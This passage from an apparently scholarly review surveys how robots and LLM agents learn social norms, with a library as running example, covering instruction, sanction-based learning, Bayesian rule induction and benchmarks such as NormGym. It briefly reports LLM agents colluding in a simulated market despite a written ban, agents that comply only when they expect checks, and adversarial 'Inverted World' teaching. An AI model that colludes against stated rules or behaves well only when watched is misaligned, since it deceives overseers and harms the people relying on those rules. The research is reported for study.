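| 1 for, 1 against | 0.47 | 0.53 | No |
| 2 for, 1 against | 0.91 | 0.92 | Yes |
| 2 for, 2 against | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| 3 for, 2 against | 0.91 | 0.91 | Yes |

The first and fifth rows show the advantage of the method, since a single probability of 0.5 could mean either that nobody has spoken or that people disagree. The other rows show that a lead of one sentence is always enough at these settings, so the program would accept a ban that 101 sentences supported and 100 opposed. A designer could fix this weakness by lowering the weight of each sentence or by reporting close results to a person.

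Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that taught a norm and 135 that did not, including deliberately misleading ones such as "Karli yelled in the library". It recognised all 100 and wrongly found a norm in four of the other 135. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned.

The perfect score on the questions shows that the program stores and combines sentences correctly. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary users could teach the program, because Olson and Forbus wrote or simplified many of the sentences and made sure they covered the patterns in the rules. The questions also tested only what the sentences had stated.

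### Teachers who change their minds or disagree

A teacher's later instructions may conflict with earlier ones. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2025) gives an example in which Karli tells an agent that it may share her medical records but must not tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. The agent can then answer her daughter's questions about Karli's health, but must refuse when her husband asks about a particular medicine.

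The agent treats an action as forbidden unless a permission covers it. A later ban cancels a permission if the ban covers everything the permission allowed. A ban that covers only part of what the permission allowed creates an exception to it, regardless of which came first. If Karli starts with a general ban and later permits one thing, that thing is allowed.

These rules favor privacy. If Karli later says that the agent may share her records with anyone, it will still keep her prescriptions from her husband, because the earlier, narrower ban still applies. To lift it, she has to mention her husband and the prescriptions specifically. That suits medical records, but a librarian who told the shelving robot "you can go anywhere now" would be puzzled to find it still avoiding one corridor because of an earlier instruction.

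When several people disagree, the program must also weigh how reliable each of them is. *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* (Olson and Forbus, 2024) gives the example of a visitor to an island who wants to know whether people must wear shoes in public. A friend whispers in the library that shoes are not required, and the visitor assigns this testimony a reliability of 0.9. A barista whose boss has just scolded him shouts at a customer to put on shoes, and the visitor assigns this a reliability of only 0.3. Combining the two gives a belief of 0.86 that shoes are not required and 0.04 that they are.

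In this theory, the order of the statements makes no difference, and hearing about the same statement twice adds nothing. The hearer always keeps some doubt about every speaker, so no single speaker can make the hearer certain. The hearer estimates a speaker's reliability by considering how often they themselves would be honest in the speaker's position. A newly installed machine has no such experience, and Olson and Forbus leave this problem open.

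Olson and Forbus also point out that one person could flood the system with separate statements. By the table above, a student who types "you may eat here" three times on different days would outweigh two librarians who each forbid it once. They suggest counting only each speaker's latest statement. The library would then need to identify each speaker, as it does for fines.

### Malicious teachers

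Counting speakers does not help if most of them are lying. In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) tested this extreme case with an "Inverted World", a set of lessons in which every evaluation is reversed, so that hitting people is a duty. They gave one version of their program five fixed principles: four forbid harming people, treating them unfairly, limiting their freedom or blocking their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping them.

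If the program can connect an action to one of these principles, the principle overrides anything people have taught it. For example, its general knowledge includes the facts that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it, so no amount of teaching can make it classify kicking a dog as acceptable. If it finds no connection, it accepts the local custom.

| | With principles | Without principles |
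|---|---|---|
| Moral cases judged correctly | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Of these, cases that depend on a ban | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Of these, cases that depend on a duty to help | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Harmless customs learned | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The program fails on duties because a ban on harm applies to every kind of harm, while a duty to help does not require every kind of help. It therefore accepted lessons against helping people. It rejected only one custom, talking back to a teacher, which it classed as harm.

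The score for bans somewhat overstates how well the program did, because Olson and Forbus added missing concepts to its knowledge by hand and, where earlier studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, chose the label that matched their principles. A fixed ban on blocking access to resources could also cause trouble in a library, where a robot might conclude that it is wrong to refuse a reserved book to the next person who asks for it.

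Malle and colleagues recognise that some people will try to corrupt a learning machine, but they compare this with the risks that children face. They trust the community to make up for its bad teachers. That is reasonable for a robot among colleagues who see one another daily. A booking agent on a public website may hear mostly from strangers, so it needs some rules that users cannot change. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) separates learning what a population believes from adopting its norms. The booking agent could then record that many students think overstaying is fine without starting to allow it.

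### Correcting proposals before deployment

Instruction depends on teachers remembering every norm, and people volunteer fewer prohibitions than requirements. Malle and colleagues proposed a norm-learning game in which a robot starts with the norms its designer has collected and suggests what it would do, and people correct its suggestions. The game takes place in text or virtual reality, so the robot can suggest seriously harmful actions without hurting anyone.

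A round for a nursing robot would go like this:

1. The teacher names the context and sets a task, such as taking Ms Jones's medication from the front desk to her room.
2. The robot retrieves its norms for that context and proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The teacher approves the plan or says what is wrong with it.
4. The program updates its norms according to the type of error.
5. The robot tries again, and the refined list becomes the starting point for the next teacher.

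| Error | What the teacher does | What the program changes |
|---|---|---|
| The robot mistakes one context for another | Names the context and the features that identify it | Links those features to the context |
| A norm is missing | States what else the robot must do here | Adds the action to the list for that context |
| The robot gives one action too much priority | States which action matters more | Adjusts the deontic force and keeps both actions |

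Suppose the robot's norm of entering rooms whenever the door is open has a force of 0.5, and its norm of announcing itself has a force of 0.3 (both numbers are invented). A teacher who tells the robot that announcing itself matters more has ranked the two norms but hasn't said how far apart they are, so any value above 0.5 for announcing would fit. Malle and colleagues suggest that teachers could also choose from a scale of words such as "suggested" and "required", which would narrow the range.

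Many norms seem to contradict each other only because the program hasn't distinguished the contexts in which they apply. For example, a robot may first learn to be quiet in a patient's room and later learn to answer when a patient asks a question. The program can keep both norms by recording a patient's room where the patient has asked a question as a separate context.

The game reveals a missing ban only if the robot proposes an action that the ban would forbid. A robot that proposes only cautious plans would finish the game with many gaps in its list. A designer could address this by having the robot propose some doubtful actions on purpose, such as moving a reader's bag to reach a shelf.

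Malle and colleagues had not fully tested the game when they proposed it in 2020, but later studies examined parts of it. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot how to behave in a healthcare setting. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, people taught norms to a simulated robot using both instructions and ratings of its actions. They chose between the two methods based on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning.

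Many learning programs accept only one kind of feedback, but the same work combines both kinds in one algorithm. It treats a set of norms as a reward function and considers how likely the teacher's feedback would be under different reward functions. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) showed that a robot could learn this way in a navigation task with constraints similar to norms. With this method, a library could let its staff teach a robot in whichever way came naturally.

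### Rules learned by rote

A pupil can repeat a rule and still apply it badly. The shelving robot might learn never to touch a reader's belongings, and so leave a laptop under a dripping pipe. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm, and that reinforcement learning and similar data-driven methods are inadequate for capturing it.

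The sentence-learning program can also make the opposite mistake of applying a rule too narrowly. In 2023, Olson and Forbus still listed generalizing from not smoking in homes to not smoking in coffee shops as future work. A designer can detect both problems by testing the robot on cases its lessons didn't include and asking it to give the purpose of the rule as well as its wording. Storing the value behind each norm would help, because the robot could infer from "protect readers' property" that it should move the laptop.

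### Prompting and training an LLM agent

An LLM agent can take a norm as an ordinary sentence, without a parser or a frame. The designer can put the sentence in the prompt, where the model reads it each time it acts, or the developer can train the model to follow the norm without a reminder. Training may use examples of good behaviour or a written set of principles. In one common method, the model drafts answers, criticises them against the principles and rewrites them, and the developer then trains it on the rewritten answers.

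A norm in the prompt is most useful when the model lacks the information, as in the 2026 test where a list of norms let GPT-4.1 resolve almost every ambiguous request. In the simulated market the same year, the written ban on collusion did not reliably restrain the profit-seeking models. The models and tasks differed, so the contrast does not prove that the profit motive caused the different results. A library should still test its booking agent with a goal that conflicts with the rules, such as filling as many rooms as possible.

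A language model keeps the norms it learned in training wherever it is used, including places where they do not fit. Language models predict differences between societies poorly, so a model used in a library abroad may confidently follow the norms of its training text. People there would have no written rule to inspect and correct.

In the 2026 road-crossing experiment, stating principles worked better than copying people. But every network was tested on the game it had trained for, so the result does not show which method would work better in a new situation, such as a roundabout. The experiment also compared two ways of producing training examples and did not compare prompting with training.

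To compare prompting and training fairly, a tester could teach one norm, such as leaving a seat alone while a coat is on it, to two copies of the same model, prompting one and training the other. The tester could then replace the coat with a scarf, set off a fire alarm, and offer a reward for every seat the agent frees during exam week. Until somebody has run such a test on the model in use, the library would be wise to put its local rules in the prompt, because staff can read them there and change them the same day. Rules that must hold even when a user tries to persuade the agent to break them need a check outside the model.

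### From fear of a fine to a habit

The methods described so far give an agent a norm but do not explain why it should keep following the norm when nobody is watching. People often obey a norm at first to avoid punishment and later obey it without thinking. Researchers call this change internalisation, and EMIL-I-A, an agent architecture from the 2010s, models it.

Its designers describe three levels of internalisation. At the first, an agent follows a norm for its own sake and no longer needs the threat of a sanction. At the second, the norm has become a personal goal, as when someone who gave up meat for ethical reasons comes to dislike the taste. At the third, compliance is a habit, like braking at a red light. The simulated agents implement only the first level, though once they have internalised a norm they follow it automatically, without weighing the drawbacks.

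A new EMIL-I-A agent forms the beliefs that a norm exists, that it applies to the agent and that others enforce it. It obeys if the chance of punishment seems high enough. Meanwhile it keeps a score for the norm's salience, meaning how important and active the norm seems in the group, on a scale from 0 to 1. Several kinds of event change the score:

| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent itself keeps or breaks the norm | +0.99 or −0.99 |
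| A neighbour keeps the norm | +0.33 |
| A neighbour breaks it and nobody reacts | −0.66 |
| Somebody imposes a fine without explanation | +0.33 |
| Somebody imposes a fine and names the broken norm | +0.99 |
| Somebody states the norm | +0.99 |

If none of the other events occur, the score falls once more than a third of the neighbours break the norm without any reaction. A fine with an explanation raises the score three times as much as a fine alone.

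An agent internalises a norm once the norm's salience score has reached 1 and the agent has weighed the costs ten times in a row and made the same decision each time. It keeps monitoring salience afterwards. If the score falls to 0 and a rival norm for the same situation scores higher, the agent drops the old norm and goes back to weighing costs. It can also break an internalised norm in an emergency that has a higher score.

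The designers tested 50 agents in a simulated market where agents provide services to one another. Providing a service takes time, so a selfish agent prefers to use other agents' services and offer none. One norm required agents to always share their services, and the other required them to share only when they could maintain high quality. Over 20,000 steps, the simulation changed how many clients a service could handle and how much quality users wanted. The agents switched to the norm that suited each new situation.

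Mixed groups completed more successful exchanges the more EMIL-I-A agents they contained. The other agents learned only from their own payoffs. They shared only when punishment was likely, and never punished anyone because punishing reduced their payoffs. The EMIL-I-A agents ignored that loss when deciding whether to punish. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of internalisation, since some or all of the benefit could come from their willingness to punish at a loss. Agents that recognised and enforced norms but never internalised them would have made a better control group.

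When no agent knew the norms at the start, the group never recognised either one, because no agent ever stated them. The rest of the group did learn the norms if a tenth of the agents already knew them. After about 5,000 steps, the number who had known them at the start no longer mattered. A library that brings in twenty new agents at once should include a few that already know the rules and state them.

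When agents broke the norm in an emergency, onlookers counted the justified exception as an unpunished violation. Frequent emergencies therefore lowered the norm's salience until agents stopped following it automatically. The simulation assumed that agents understood every message and correctly identified every violation they saw, but real robots and LLM agents would make mistakes in both.

An LLM agent with a rule in its prompt resembles an agent that has only just heard of the norm, while training the norm into the model is closer to internalisation. But a trained model usually has nothing like the salience score for detecting that the community has dropped a norm. The developer has to notice the change and retrain the model, or the library has to override the old norm in the prompt.

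### Teaching the human members

People who join an institution that uses machines have to learn rules that they could not pick up by watching others. In a library, a newcomer can see that regulars leave a chair free if it has a coat on it, but cannot see that the system counts a room as occupied until someone presses a button. Such counts-as rules are invisible because they depend on sensors and software, so the library has to state them, preferably at the door of the room where they apply.

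A briefing in advance made no significant difference to how visitors rated the tour-guiding robots, so briefings may achieve little. However, the ratings measured whether the robots seemed understandable and natural, so visitors might still have learned something useful. Staff could test what new students learned from a briefing with a short rehearsal, in which the students book, share and release an imaginary room and staff see which steps they get wrong.

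Explanations given with a sanction have better empirical support. An experiment published in 2013 found that punishment increased cooperation among human participants when it came with a message about the norm. Staff who fine someone for overstaying should therefore state the rule and mention the person who was waiting. They should also explain exceptions. If a librarian lets a student with a broken ankle keep a room past three without explaining why, the people in the queue may conclude that nobody enforces the limit any more.

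Teaching a robot norms can also show its teachers where they disagree. In the norm-learning game, Malle and colleagues want the robot to compare the feedback of all its teachers, point out inconsistencies and ask for clarification. For example, day staff might have told it to interrupt readers who take phone calls, while night staff told it to leave them alone. The two groups may not have known that they disagreed, and once the robot points this out, the community can discuss which norm it wants.

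Members need to see what the robot has already learned to teach it well. People choose how to teach a robot partly by how expert it seems, so one that moves smoothly but knows few norms could get too little instruction. A screen at the desk could list the robot's current norms in plain language, with the reason for each and the name of the person who taught it. Members who understand those reasons will also be better able to judge whether a norm should change.

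## Learning norms from who is punished for what

A new student learns that each reader gets only one desk in exam week by seeing a regular glare at somebody who has spread notes over two. Nobody is likely to tell the shelving robot about this rule, but it could learn such norms the same way, from what people do and how others react. Researchers have built agents that learn from sanctions, agents that learn from conduct alone, and LLM agents that must interpret both.

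### A game with a public record of sanctions

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) extends the Markov game so that some actions count as sanctions and every agent is informed of every sanction.

| Term | Definition | In the library |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioning opportunity | Agent i is able to punish agent j | Ana sits within earshot of Ben, who is on the phone |
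| Disapproval event | i punishes j with its next action | Ana tells Ben off |
| Approval event | i has the opportunity and does not punish j | Ana goes on reading |
| Context | What i has observed before deciding | Ana has heard Ben talking for two minutes |

An approval event requires no sign of approval, so Ana only has to do nothing.

At each step, every agent receives a record of the previous step as a set of entries (i, j, c, z). In each entry, agent i could have punished agent j in context c, and z is 1 if i punished j and 0 if not. Agents do not see one another's rewards. This suits a society of humans and machines, because people cannot continuously report how satisfied they are, but human drivers and self-driving cars can both punish by honking.

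Everyone has to know in advance which events are sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that drivers honk to warn of danger as well as to punish, but think the context usually makes the meaning clear.

### A classifier and a motive to punish

Their agent adds two parts to an ordinary learning program. The first is a classifier, a neural network that takes a context c and estimates the probability Ψ(c) that the group would disapprove. Each agent trains its own classifier on the public record. The second is a motive to punish in line with the group, which takes the form of an extra reward:

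- +α if the agent punishes when Ψ(c) is at least 0.5
- −β if the agent punishes when Ψ(c) is below 0.5
- 0 if the agent does not punish

β was twice α in the main experiments, so punishing against the group's pattern cost more than punishing with it earned. The agent gets no extra reward for obeying a norm. It learns to obey because other agents punish it when it does not.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested groups of these agents in two games. In the berry game, 16 agents eat and replant red, green and blue berries. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting mostly one colour. But half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. All the agents would also rather eat than plant. In the cleaning game, apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one of two types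 of pollution, and cleaning leaves less time for eating.

Agents punish one another with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards removes it from the game for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. An agent's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned, and agents that have only been eating turn grey. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to chocolate on a child's face, which lets an adult scold the child without having seen the theft. Library readers show fewer signs of what they have done, since a student who has just finished a phone call looks like any other.

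The comparison agents used the same learning algorithm, A3C, without the classifier or motive. Over 20 runs of the berry game, groups with both planted more than half the field in one colour on average, and they earned more in total even after subtracting losses from punishment. They also did better in ten runs of the cleaning game. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the gains did not come from punishing less. The groups aimed their punishments differently, and in the berry game an agent became more likely to get hit if it planted the wrong colour or nothing.

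Vinitsky and colleagues call the process a bandwagon effect because it magnifies patterns that arise by chance while the agents are still acting almost at random. Some groups therefore settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. Every agent earned 1 point per berry from a blue field, though a red field would have given half of them 2 points per berry and the rest 1. The group stayed with blue because any agent that tried to replant the field in red would have risked punishment.

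Agents also hit rivals to get at their berries, and these hits are recorded as disapproval. The classifier therefore could not distinguish a norm that began as bullying from one that began as actual disapproval.

Vinitsky and colleagues then changed parts of the design in the cleaning game:

| Change | Effect on the group's total reward |
|---|---|
| The classifier never stops learning | Rises early, then falls quickly |
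| Each agent learns only from sanctions it observes itself | Lower than with the public record, but better than the comparison agents |
| The reward and penalty for punishing are equal | Slightly lower, but still better than the comparison agents |

The first row shows why they froze the classifier partway through training in the main experiments. The fall may occur because once agents stop doing a forbidden act, the record contains no new examples of it, and the network stops classifying it as forbidden.

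A frozen classifier cannot detect that a norm has changed, however. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots may perpetuate obsolete norms if they cannot keep up with such changes. A library robot whose classifier was frozen during exam week would keep enforcing that week's limit of one desk per reader all summer.

### Practice on a pointless rule

Many norms, such as rules about what colour to wear to a funeral, have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Researchers call these silly rules. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that silly rules can help a group learn to enforce a useful rule (*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, 2020).

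In the game, eight agents look for berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every berry it eats is worth only 1 point. The delay makes it hard for the agent to work out which berry harmed it. Agents can punish each other with a beam that takes 20 points from the agent firing it and 35 from the agent it hits.

Köster and colleagues compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the others see it change colour. Anyone who then punishes it receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

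The groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison, but the groups with one taboo did, and the groups with two spent even less time poisoned. Late in training, the groups with two taboos also ate fewer taboo berries in total, although they had twice as many kinds to avoid.

A second taboo helps because it produces more offenders early in training, which gives the agents more practice at punishing. They need this practice because they see only coloured pixels and have to learn to recognise an offender, approach it and aim. Once they punish reliably, eating a taboo berry brings a predictable and immediate penalty, which is much easier to learn from than a delayed poison. Some groups with one taboo also relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but no group with two did.

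A correct punishment moves 35 points from the offender to the punisher, but the group still loses the 20 points deducted for firing. A mistaken one loses the group 55. Avoiding the poison saves 3 points on each later berry, so a correct punishment makes up for its 20-point loss only if it prevents a poisoning that would have affected at least seven berries. Punishing somebody for eating a harmless berry prevents no poisoning, so it can benefit the group only as practice. The middle of training, most clearly its third and fourth tenths, was the only period when groups with two taboos had a higher total reward than groups with one. A later journal paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, also reports that the additional taboo improved overall returns.

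The game supplied the taboos, marked offenders, and rewarded every correct punishment. Library readers get no reward for telling people off, so the result does not show that inventing rules would make them better at it. A designer could more plausibly add a few arbitrary rules to a robot's simulated training and remove them before the robot meets any readers.

### Inferring a rule from what people avoid

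Sanctions become rare when nearly everyone complies. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built an agent that needs none. It assumes that the others share a set of norms while pursuing their own interests, and it looks for cases where they pass up something they would otherwise want. It updates its belief in each possible rule with Bayes' theorem:

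P(rule | conduct) = P(conduct | rule) × P(rule) / P(conduct)

Suppose the robot is unsure whether there is a rule against sitting in the armchair by the issue desk, and it starts with a belief of 50 per cent. If there is a rule, people who need a seat avoid the chair 90 per cent of the time. If there is none, they avoid it 50 per cent of the time. Three people in a row walk past it:

(0.5 × 0.9³) / (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.5³) = 0.729 / 0.854 ≈ 0.85

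| What the robot has seen | Belief in the rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| One person avoids the chair | 64% |
| Three people avoid it | 85% |
| Six people avoid it | 97% |
| Three people avoid it, then one sits down | 54% |

A rule that everyone keeps can therefore leave evidence, provided the observer knows what people would do without the rule. If the chair is so uncomfortable that 85 per cent would avoid it anyway, the same three people raise the robot's belief only to 54 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the three decided independently. If they were friends following one another to another table, they would be closer to a single observation.

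Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agent estimates what others would do by planning from their point of view, first as if a rule existed and then as if it did not. It can do this because it has an accurate model of the game and knows that everyone wants apples, whereas a library robot would have to guess what readers want.

In the main experiment, the learning agent considered 68 possible norms while it watched three experienced agents follow five of them. One norm prohibited entering another agent's territory where there were apples. Another required agents in the cleaner role to clean the river once it was more than 30 per cent polluted. The learning agent became confident of most of the five norms within 300 steps, while earlier agents that learned by trial and error had needed millions. Part of this advantage came from starting with a list that already included the five norms.

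The learner also accepted many norms that did not exist. By the end it had accepted 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real, or about four real norms and nine false ones. For example, the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved around while the river was more than 55 per cent polluted, and the learner inferred that moving then was forbidden. It also assessed each norm separately, so evidence for one norm could also support others that overlapped with it.

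The learner made the opposite mistake about a duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the learner's belief in this duty averaged only 0.4. Similarly, if many readers return books late, a library robot could infer that they have no duty to return them on time.

In another experiment, new agents replaced those that died. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but duties did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600. A new cleaner could learn its duties only from the one other cleaner. Every ten steps, agents also chose again which norms to follow, so they often gave up on a duty halfway through. Since people name requirements more readily than prohibitions, a designer could ask them about duties and have the robot learn bans by watching.

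### Finding out whose rules count

A library may still display an old sign banning pens that nobody obeys, and a robot that took the sign seriously would annoy people. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-4 agent an extra component for working out which authority a group actually follows.

The agent joins a farming community in which one or more chieftains announce what fruit to harvest. The other members follow fixed scripts and criticise anyone who harvests the wrong fruit. The module checks whether the community would criticise a planned action and whether each chieftain would. It gives every chieftain a weight and adjusts the weights with the weighted majority algorithm, which reduces the influence of advisers who are wrong. If each mismatch with the community's view halves a chieftain's weight, four in a row reduce it to a sixteenth of its original value.

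Sarkar and colleagues point out that many sanctions are not public, so an agent may see too few of them to train a classifier like that of Vinitsky and colleagues. Learning which of a handful of authorities the group obeys should take fewer examples. The agent can then also follow a new instruction from that authority before anyone has broken it.

In the first experiment, the group ignored its only chieftain. The agent with the module still obeyed too often when only one other member could criticise it, but almost stopped when there were five. GPT-4 without the module often kept obeying despite the criticism. In the second experiment, the group followed one of several chieftains, and the agent with the module made the right choice at least 90 per cent of the time. Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times, with members who all agreed and stated their criticism in plain words.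 Real readers would disagree about some notices and ignore others without comment.

### LLM agents as newcomers

Two papers from late 2026 made the task harder by removing the chieftains and the spoken criticism. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer joined other language models in debating difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only with those who followed an unstated style rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". A newcomer who broke the rule received only the message "No response."

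The newcomer, a small model called Gemma-3 4B, answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly when given only a record of the last ten debates. Even Claude Sonnet hardly learned the rules this way. Wynn and colleagues then tried four kinds of normative module that edited the newcomer's messages before it sent them. One imitated the other members' messages directly, another first wrote down what the rule might be, a third tracked what each member seemed to believe about the rule, and the fourth compared accepted messages with rejected ones. All four helped, but the results varied greatly with the rule and the model.

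Wynn and colleagues also gave some members personal habits that nobody enforced. The modules copied these along with the rule, even when they were designed to track sanctions. Next, the researchers limited the newcomer's answers to 200 words and introduced wasteful habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The modules copied these habits too. With Gemma 4 31B, the model that had done best, the newcomer's accuracy and rule-following rate both fell by more than half. Preschool children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when they lose something by it.

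To tell a habit from a rule, the newcomer would have to drop the habit while still following the rule, and see whether anyone objects. A newcomer that copies everything never gets this evidence. In the library, a robot that avoids a corridor because the regulars do will never find out that nobody would mind if it went in.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the other benchmark, was published in November and has much clearer sanctions. A newcomer has 200 steps to run errands in a simulated place such as a café, while a red X appears on anyone who breaks a hidden norm. The 50 norms are arbitrary, so a model cannot succeed by remembering what people usually do. Some ban a door or area, others allow movement only on certain turns, and others require a zigzag queue or reserve seats for one group. The newcomer must then complete new errands without any violations, using only what it has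 already learned. Every errand is set up so that the shortest route breaks the norm.

| Newcomer | Success in the same layout | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The models did only slightly worse in new layouts, which suggests that they learned something more general than a safe route. The figure for people shows that the task is possible, but Li and colleagues counted the best person on each norm instead of taking an average. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm.

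The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others go unpunished. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, inferred that agents must keep away from members of other groups. It then saw other agents break this supposed norm 173 times without a penalty, but dropped it only after being penalized itself. Most people who played the game said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

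Li and colleagues also gave the other members a habit that nobody enforced. GPT-5.6 Sol never treated the habit as the norm, and adding the habit lowered its success rate on only two of the eight norms tested. This looks better than the results of Wynn and colleagues, but Li and colleagues had chosen norms that GPT-5.6 Sol already followed perfectly. They also marked offenders with a red X, which gives far more information than the missing reply used by Wynn and colleagues.

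Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same kind. The best version learned both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions, and its success rate rose from zero to 13.7 per cent. It still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour, though larger models might respond better to the same training.

An LLM agent with this weakness would have to offend readers to learn from them. The library would do better to collect examples of complaints, have staff work out the norms behind them, and tell the agent those norms, because GPT-5.6 Sol was about twice as successful when it was given the norm.

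### Bad norms and hidden violations

A classifier learns whatever the group punishes, whether or not the group is right. Suppose some regulars glare at a homeless man who comes in to keep warm. A robot that learned from their glares would predict disapproval whenever he sat down, and it would be rewarded for joining in because it is motivated to punish. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that their agents could settle on harmful or deeply unfair norms, and Wynn and colleagues note that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule.

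A designer can reduce this danger by keeping the classifier but leaving out the motive to punish. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents needed the motive because they had to create norms among themselves, but a single robot among people who already have norms does not need it. The robot might still avoid serving the man, so staff should review what it has learned and give it fixed rules against mistreating people.

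*Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that teaching norms by scoring behaviour also favours agents that comply only when they expect somebody to check. It recommends regimentation for the most serious prohibitions.

### What silence means

Vinitsky and colleagues treat silence as approval, whereas in the debates of Wynn and colleagues it is the punishment. Silence in a library can mean either, but it can also mean that nobody noticed the behaviour or that the only person who minded was too shy to speak.

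Suppose a record contains 1,000 opportunities to complain. Somebody is on the phone in 100 of them, and five of these lead to a complaint. The other 900 lead to nine complaints about other things. A classifier trained on the raw record would estimate a 5 per cent chance of a complaint about a phone call. This is far below the 50 per cent threshold, so the robot would treat phone calls as approved.

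Vinitsky and colleagues' training procedure avoids this error by giving punished and unpunished moments equal weight overall. Phone calls make up 5 of the 14 punished moments and 95 of the 986 unpunished ones, so an ideal classifier would give them a score of:

(5/14) / (5/14 + 95/986) ≈ 0.79

In effect, an act counts as disapproved if people punish it more often than average. This takes account of readers who rarely complain, but it can make a tolerant library look strict. If humming is the only act anyone complains about, and only one hummer in a hundred receives a complaint, the robot will still classify humming as forbidden.

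The reason for a sanction can also be unclear. A reader who glares at someone eating crisps while talking on the phone may object to the crisps, the call or both. A robot could ask the reader which it was, but this would interrupt the reader again.

### Who can see the record

Vinitsky and colleagues imagine dashboard cameras and microphones sending every honk, and every decision not to honk, to a database that all drivers and cars can use. They argue that their approach helps with privacy because agents do not have to share their rewards or programs. This protects companies more than library readers, because the context of a complaint can include everything the complainer has seen. A library would have to protect this database as carefully as its loan and room records.

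The library would not need to store names, since the classifier uses only the context and the decision whether to punish. Video identifies a reader even without a name, so the robot should reduce each scene to a short description such as "phone call, reading room, afternoon". The robot could also learn only from its own observations and share nothing. In the cleaning game, agents that learned this way lost part of the benefit of the public record but still beat the comparison agents.

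### No people among the punishers

Programs did all the punishing in the training experiments, and people took part in NormGym only as newcomers. People who punish others may hold grudges, worry about starting an argument or let a friend off, but programs do not. People might also react differently to a rebuke from a robot than to one from a neighbour.

Robots may also influence how people enforce norms. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people learn general rules of enforcement by watching others punish some violations, and then apply those rules to new violations. If they do, a robot that scolds readers for talking on the phone, or lets them talk, could change what other readers are willing to enforce among themselves.

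## Testing what happens when people and machines share a group

A booking agent or a shelving robot may change how the library's readers treat one another as well as how they treat the machine. To see how such changes spread, a tester has to put several people and machines in one group. Tests with one person and one machine, such as the road-crossing game or the letter game with a child and a robot, cannot show this.

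### Separating a machine's behaviour from its label

If students cooperate less with the booking agent than with a librarian, the agent may be behaving badly, or the students may dislike dealing with a machine. In 2019, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues separated these explanations using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each participant played with a person or a bot, and the researchers told some participants truthfully which it was and lied to others. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reports that the bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with bots.

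Many later experiments use only part of this design. Some use only people and label some of them as AI, so that any difference comes from the label. These experiments cannot show how a real agent would behave. Others use real agents but tell participants little about which group members are agents, so they cannot show how people would treat an agent they recognised.

### Describing a shape together

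Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, used real agents. Groups of 24 players spent 40 rounds describing the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces that one player might see as a rabbit and another as a set of triangles. In each round, a program paired the players at random, and each wrote one English sentence without seeing their partner's. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more for higher scores. They knew the group might include AI agents, but not how many.

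Chen and colleagues measured agreement by averaging the similarity score over all pairs of players in the last round.

| Agents | People | Agreement | Compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

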